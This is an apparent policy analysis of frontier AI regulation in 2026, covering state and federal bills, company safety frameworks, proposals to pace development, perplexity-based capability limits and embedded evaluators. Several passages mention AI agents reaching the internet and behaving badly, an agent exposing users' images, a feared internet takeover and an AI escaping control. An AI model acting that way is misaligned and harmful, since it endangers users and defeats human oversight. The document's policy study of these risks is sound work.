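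State laws will matter during that wait, and none of the three bills would override stronger ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden stronger state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that developers could face fewer working rules than before if Congress overrode state laws at once and federal evaluators took years to start work.

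### Frameworks that came before the law

Developers published safety frameworks, the main requirement of the state laws, well before they had to. In a framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and how it will respond. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California did not require frameworks until January 2026.

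Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks before Wiener had introduced even SB 1047, so they were not complying early with a particular bill, though they may have expected some kind of regulation and hoped to influence it. The frameworks probably influenced legislation more than the reverse, with legislators requiring what the leading companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

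Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty can still affect what a developer does later, because commercial pressure can lead it to quietly weaken a voluntary framework. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any important change within 30 days.

According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later. If developers meet the White House deadline, the Illinois law may appear to have no effect in 2028, although it would prevent them from dismissing their auditors once the White House lost interest.

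### The case for waiting

Some writers think legislatures are acting too quickly. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the idea of a real option, from finance, to regulation. A company that can build a factory now or later may do better to wait until it knows more about demand, and the right to wait is worth money. Regulators can similarly act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are.

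The argument can be checked with an invented example in which a rule would cost developers $100 million a year. There is an even chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $300 million of harm a year. Otherwise it prevents nothing. After a year, everyone will know whether the danger is real. The table shows the expected benefit over ten years, minus the rule's cost.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
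|---|---|
| A permanent rule in force now | $500 million |
| Wait a year, then impose the rule at once if the danger is real | $900 million |
| Wait a year, then take 22 months to pass and apply the rule if the danger is real | $717 million |
| A rule in force now that expires after a year unless the danger proves real | $950 million |

Rinehart is right that waiting can beat a permanent rule, and here it does, even if the legislature is as slow as New York's was. But waiting is worth $183 million more if officials can impose the rule as soon as the answer is known. An early law that gave officials a standing power and required little else would therefore make waiting more valuable. Rinehart answers that officials already have plenty of tools, including consumer protection and product recalls. Some of these work, but in June the government had to use export law against Fable 5 because nothing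 better was available.

The rule that expires does best, though high setup costs could reverse that result. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, which set an expiry date, for any AI statute that legislators insist on passing. They also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until the agency is ready to enforce it. The EU's last-minute postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems had a similar effect, but with a sunrise clause companies would have known in advance what the start depended on.

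Dickinson and Frazier worry more that statutes are hard to remove. Companies reorganize around them, and a rule from one large market can spread everywhere. California's flammability standard for furniture became a national one in practice, and people only later understood the health harms of the flame retardants manufacturers used to meet it. Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the body of principles that judges develop case by case, because words like "reasonable" can apply to any technology.

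Courts can work out over several years what counts as reasonable behavior for a chatbot, but liability protects poorly against catastrophes whose damages no company could pay.

The state laws also avoid much of the rigidity that Dickinson and Frazier fear. They mostly require a developer to publish its own safety plan and follow it, and the developer can revise the plan when its models change. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that a company can write a plan that promises very little.

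Dickinson also warns that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. In September, Schiff welcomed the biggest AI companies' requests for regulation (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Dickinson would probably see those requests as a warning sign. Rules that apply only above a high revenue threshold should burden smaller rivals less, but they don't stop the largest companies from lobbying for weak ones.

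All of these arguments for waiting assume that mistakes are recoverable. The danger in the example might include a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster during the 34 months before a late rule took effect. If an early rule would have prevented that disaster, waiting would add $500 million in expected losses, making it much worse than even the permanent rule. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually acted after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation agency in response to a 1956 midair collision. Regulators could learn from that crash and make later flights safer, but Mark and Scher doubt there would be a similar chance to recover from an AI system that had surpassed human intelligence and escaped control.

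## Proposals to make the next model wait for checks

If a developer releases a new model every two months and a regulator needs six months to respond to each one, the regulator can keep up only if it works faster or the developer waits. In 2026, AI company employees, chief executives and outside researchers all proposed some form of waiting. Most of these proposals depend on laws or agreements that do not exist yet, but Anthropic has already postponed one large training run on its own by at least six weeks.

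### How a wait changes the arithmetic

Suppose a developer takes two months to build each model and an independent team takes three months to check it. If the developer builds the next model during the check, it still releases a model every two months. If it has to wait for the check to finish before building the next model, the release interval, R, rises to five months. The table shows how many more models the developer would release before each response took effect.

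| Response | L (months) | Releases if R = 2 | Releases if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of Fable 5 after the Commerce Department's order | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's first restrictions after its agents reached the internet | About 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average wait for a yearly insurance renewal or audit | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to effect | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | 22 | 11 | 4.4 |

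The wait would matter most for responses that take between two and five months, such as an order that officials issue after a short investigation, because they would arrive before the next release instead of after it. The chance that a yearly insurance renewal falls before the next release would rise from 17% to 42%. A new law would still arrive at least two releases late.

If the next model doesn't have to wait for checks on the last one, the checks fall behind. A team that can check only one model at a time finishes the first in month 5, when the second has been out for a month. The sixth model comes out in month 12, but the team doesn't finish checking it until month 20. Open-weight developers usually match a closed model in four to seven months, so by then anyone could probably download an equivalent.

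### Five proposals

"Pacing" became the usual word for slowing AI development without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack plans that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never appear. The main proposals differ widely.

| Proposal | What triggers the wait | Who decides | How long | Enforcement |
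|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | A future need to slow down | Left open | Left open | Tools that the US government would help build |
| Amodei, September | Safety work falling behind capabilities | Companies and democratic governments | Long enough for safeguards and outside confirmation | Evaluators inside companies, with government support |
| Amodei, November | A model with significantly greater capabilities | A qualified agency | 60 to 90 days at first | Federal law |
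| Altman and Brockman, November | A model reaching an agreed capability limit | Developers, through shared standards | Until the developer shows adequate safeguards | Not specified |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues, October | The end of each build | The developer at first, later an independent supervisor | Until a review defined in advance is complete | Publication, then a contract, then law |

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help building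 tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, so it did not commit the signatories' employers to using them.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further, proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it making models safer. That is much longer than any single wait he has proposed since, though repeated waits could add up.

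His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

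Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own plan the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how far the most capable AI may surpass people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people's own abilities grew. Such a limit could delay a model for much longer than 90 days, or not at all if the developer had its safeguards ready when it reached the limit.

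Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to start by publishing two numbers for every new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it set beforehand. The developer would also state in advance which parts of the review must be finished before the next major step.

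Comparing the two numbers is meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. The numbers do not have to be equal, since a good review can be quick or can take longer than training. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate both numbers, for instance by starting the building clock late, so they want an independent supervisor to take over the clocks and keep the raw records.

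A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a wait that lasts until the model is safe enough, because anyone can check whether 90 days have passed. But the 90 days may run out before the team understands the model. A wait that depends on safeguards avoids this problem, but someone has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects such decisions to be contested because the science of assessing these risks is still so weak. Amodei's plan partly combines the two approaches by setting a minimum number of days and letting an agency add more.

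### Predicting text as a measure of capability

A limit tied to capability requires a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has tracked this number privately for years.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers test it on text it has not seen by recording the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

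OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. This small change in loss accompanied an enormous change in ability, so anyone setting a limit based on loss would have to place it very precisely.

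The loss has also begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's data that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If developers had to pass a three-month check each time the loss fell by 0.02, and could carry out the check while approaching the limit, the old rate would have given them eleven months between limits and they would never have had to wait. At the new rate, they would reach the next limit in about seven weeks and wait another six. A limit of this kind slows developers more when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed release schedule.

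Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and it would push them toward reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes later in training and can make a model more capable without changing the pretraining loss. Kaplan warns that relying on it more "may be a more dangerous path".

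Kaplan's own figures support the first objection. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Each company also tests on its own code, so 0.8 at one company does not mean the same as 0.8 at another. Pachocki had already conceded that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not fully reflect gains from reasoning. A shared test set would make scores easier to compare, but developers might eventually train on it, so an independent body would have to keep it secret.

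Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, those with equally good base models still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because developers would probably put more effort into later training once they could not improve pretraining.

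Perplexity still has an advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. It also gives an early warning, since a developer can measure it before further training turns the base model into a useful agent. It would work better as one of several triggers, alongside tests of what the finished model can do, than as the only one.

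### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company wants time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

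Training of the new generation starts in January, so it will reach customers later than that. In the meantime, Anthropic can keep improving models built on its existing base. A single delay also moves the schedule back without lengthening later intervals between releases. If one release slipped by the full six weeks, the interval before it would grow from about ten weeks to sixteen, and the next could be ten again.

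Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for catching misuse, and this delayed some launches. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on future models. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says it may get longer.

The shorter wait may matter more than the longer delay. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which models how AI could speed up its own development. The project's model gives these median estimates.

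| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but a small number makes sense because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when training starts. The 14-day wait would apply again to every advance. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the waits assume that companies observe the waits throughout the period, even for small improvements.

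OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The pause followed several security incidents, including one in which an agent exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch. OpenAI says the pause really hurt it competitively. The pause looks more like a response to incidents than an early version of the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed two months later.

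Outsiders can check only some of this. They can see that Anthropic has not released a new model, but not whether one was ready. The November start date was an internal plan, so they have to trust Amodei that training would otherwise have begun then. The 14-day rule is the hardest to verify because it concerns what thousands of employees do with a model inside the company.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, using the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could check computing records to confirm that no large pretraining run began in December, and usage logs to see whether staff used a new model on AI research during the 14 days. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry.

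Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank does not pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders and finally freeze a product. Anthropic's evaluators can look, warn and publish, but cannot stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a pooled fund and give them a contractual power to halt certain actions. Until evaluators have that power, one who discovers in January that the security work is unfinished can only make it embarrassing for Anthropic to proceed.

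### Rivals who keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the most obvious obstacle. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing, regardless of what the others do. If one developer waits three months after each model and its rival does not, the developer that waits makes two releases in ten months and its rival makes five. Customers, researchers and investors might well move to the rival. Amodei himself called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

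A sceptic quoted by Scientific American predicted that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk's later endorsement of Amodei's September essay does not disprove the prediction. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's November announcement, Google DeepMind credited progress in its Gemini models to self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow.

Amodei's first answer is a federal law, which would bind every US developer at once, so none would lose its place by waiting. Until such a law passes, he relies on what he calls a "race to the top". He asks researchers who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's own standard is still far too low for others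 to copy. The race also seems more likely to spread practices that attract staff at little expense than a long delay that would lose a company market share.

Foreign developers are harder to include. If American releases are delayed, open-weight equivalents could follow each one sooner, as with the government's 30-day reviews. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls and seek cooperation with China on safety, and the White House has arranged a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

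Lifland thinks the United States cannot make the risk very small on its own, because that would take many years of slower progress and its lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right about how long the safety work will take, a 90-day wait is only a first step, though it could still be useful if it gives companies and officials practice at stopping.

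Publishing how long it took to build and check a model avoids much of the competitive problem, because it reveals little about how the model works and does not require the developer to slow down. If one developer's checks take longer than its rivals', customers and officials can ask the rivals what they left out. But publication does not improve safety if a company reports embarrassing numbers and carries on as before.

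### Agreements between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or hold back products. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could closely resemble such a deal, even if both wanted more time for safety work. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

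The companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to postpone its training run, and Pachocki's plan has each company adopt the common limits individually. But a company that acts alone can also reverse its decision without consulting the others. A statute that sets the wait would remove most of the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with one another. Congress could also permit agreements on safety limits while still forbidding deals on prices or customers, and officials would have to monitor the talks to keep them within those bounds.

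### A wait that stops at the company's door

A rule that delays only a model's release still lets the developer use the model internally. That matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If a developer uses a stronger model to help build its successor during a 90-day review, the successor may be ready just as soon, even though the public has to wait for the current model.

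Amodei's waiting period addresses this directly by restricting the model's use in building future models, but it leaves three gaps. First, the developer could keep using its previous model, which would already be a capable researcher. Second, the developer could improve its models in many small steps, none of them large enough to count as "significantly greater". Third, a general rule against using a model for AI research would be hard to apply when an engineer asks the model to fix a slow database that the training team also uses. Evaluators could address the second gap by measuring the total improvement since the last check, and the third by listing the systems that the new model may not touch.

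The rule would also do little about a model that was dangerous to the public on its first day. Amodei relies on mandatory testing and the government's power to block a release to deal with that danger, so Congress would need to pass those measures along with the waiting period.

### Who gains from a shared speed limit

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the leading company decide how fast all developers should move. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a company that warns that its models are dangerously powerful also tells investors that they are powerful.

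The design of the rule affects which companies benefit. If every developer waits 90 days, a company that was three months ahead stays three months ahead. Under a capability limit, its rivals can catch up once it reaches the limit. A leading company acting in its own interest should therefore prefer Amodei's wait to Altman and Brockman's limit. Amodei's support for chip controls also suits Anthropic, since the controls hold back companies that sell cheaper alternatives.

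Other parts of his plan are hard to explain as self-protection. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he says that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry seeking regulation to protect itself would usually want the federal rules to override state laws and block lawsuits. Small companies might struggle to pay for audits and resident evaluators, but a wait that applied only to models stronger than any already in use would rarely affect them.

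Karpf's objection is therefore stronger against self-regulation than against waiting. It is also stronger against OpenAI's proposal, which leaves out government, than against Amodei's request for a law. Congress could require the wait and let people whose pay does not depend on the next release choose its length, the tests and the evaluators.
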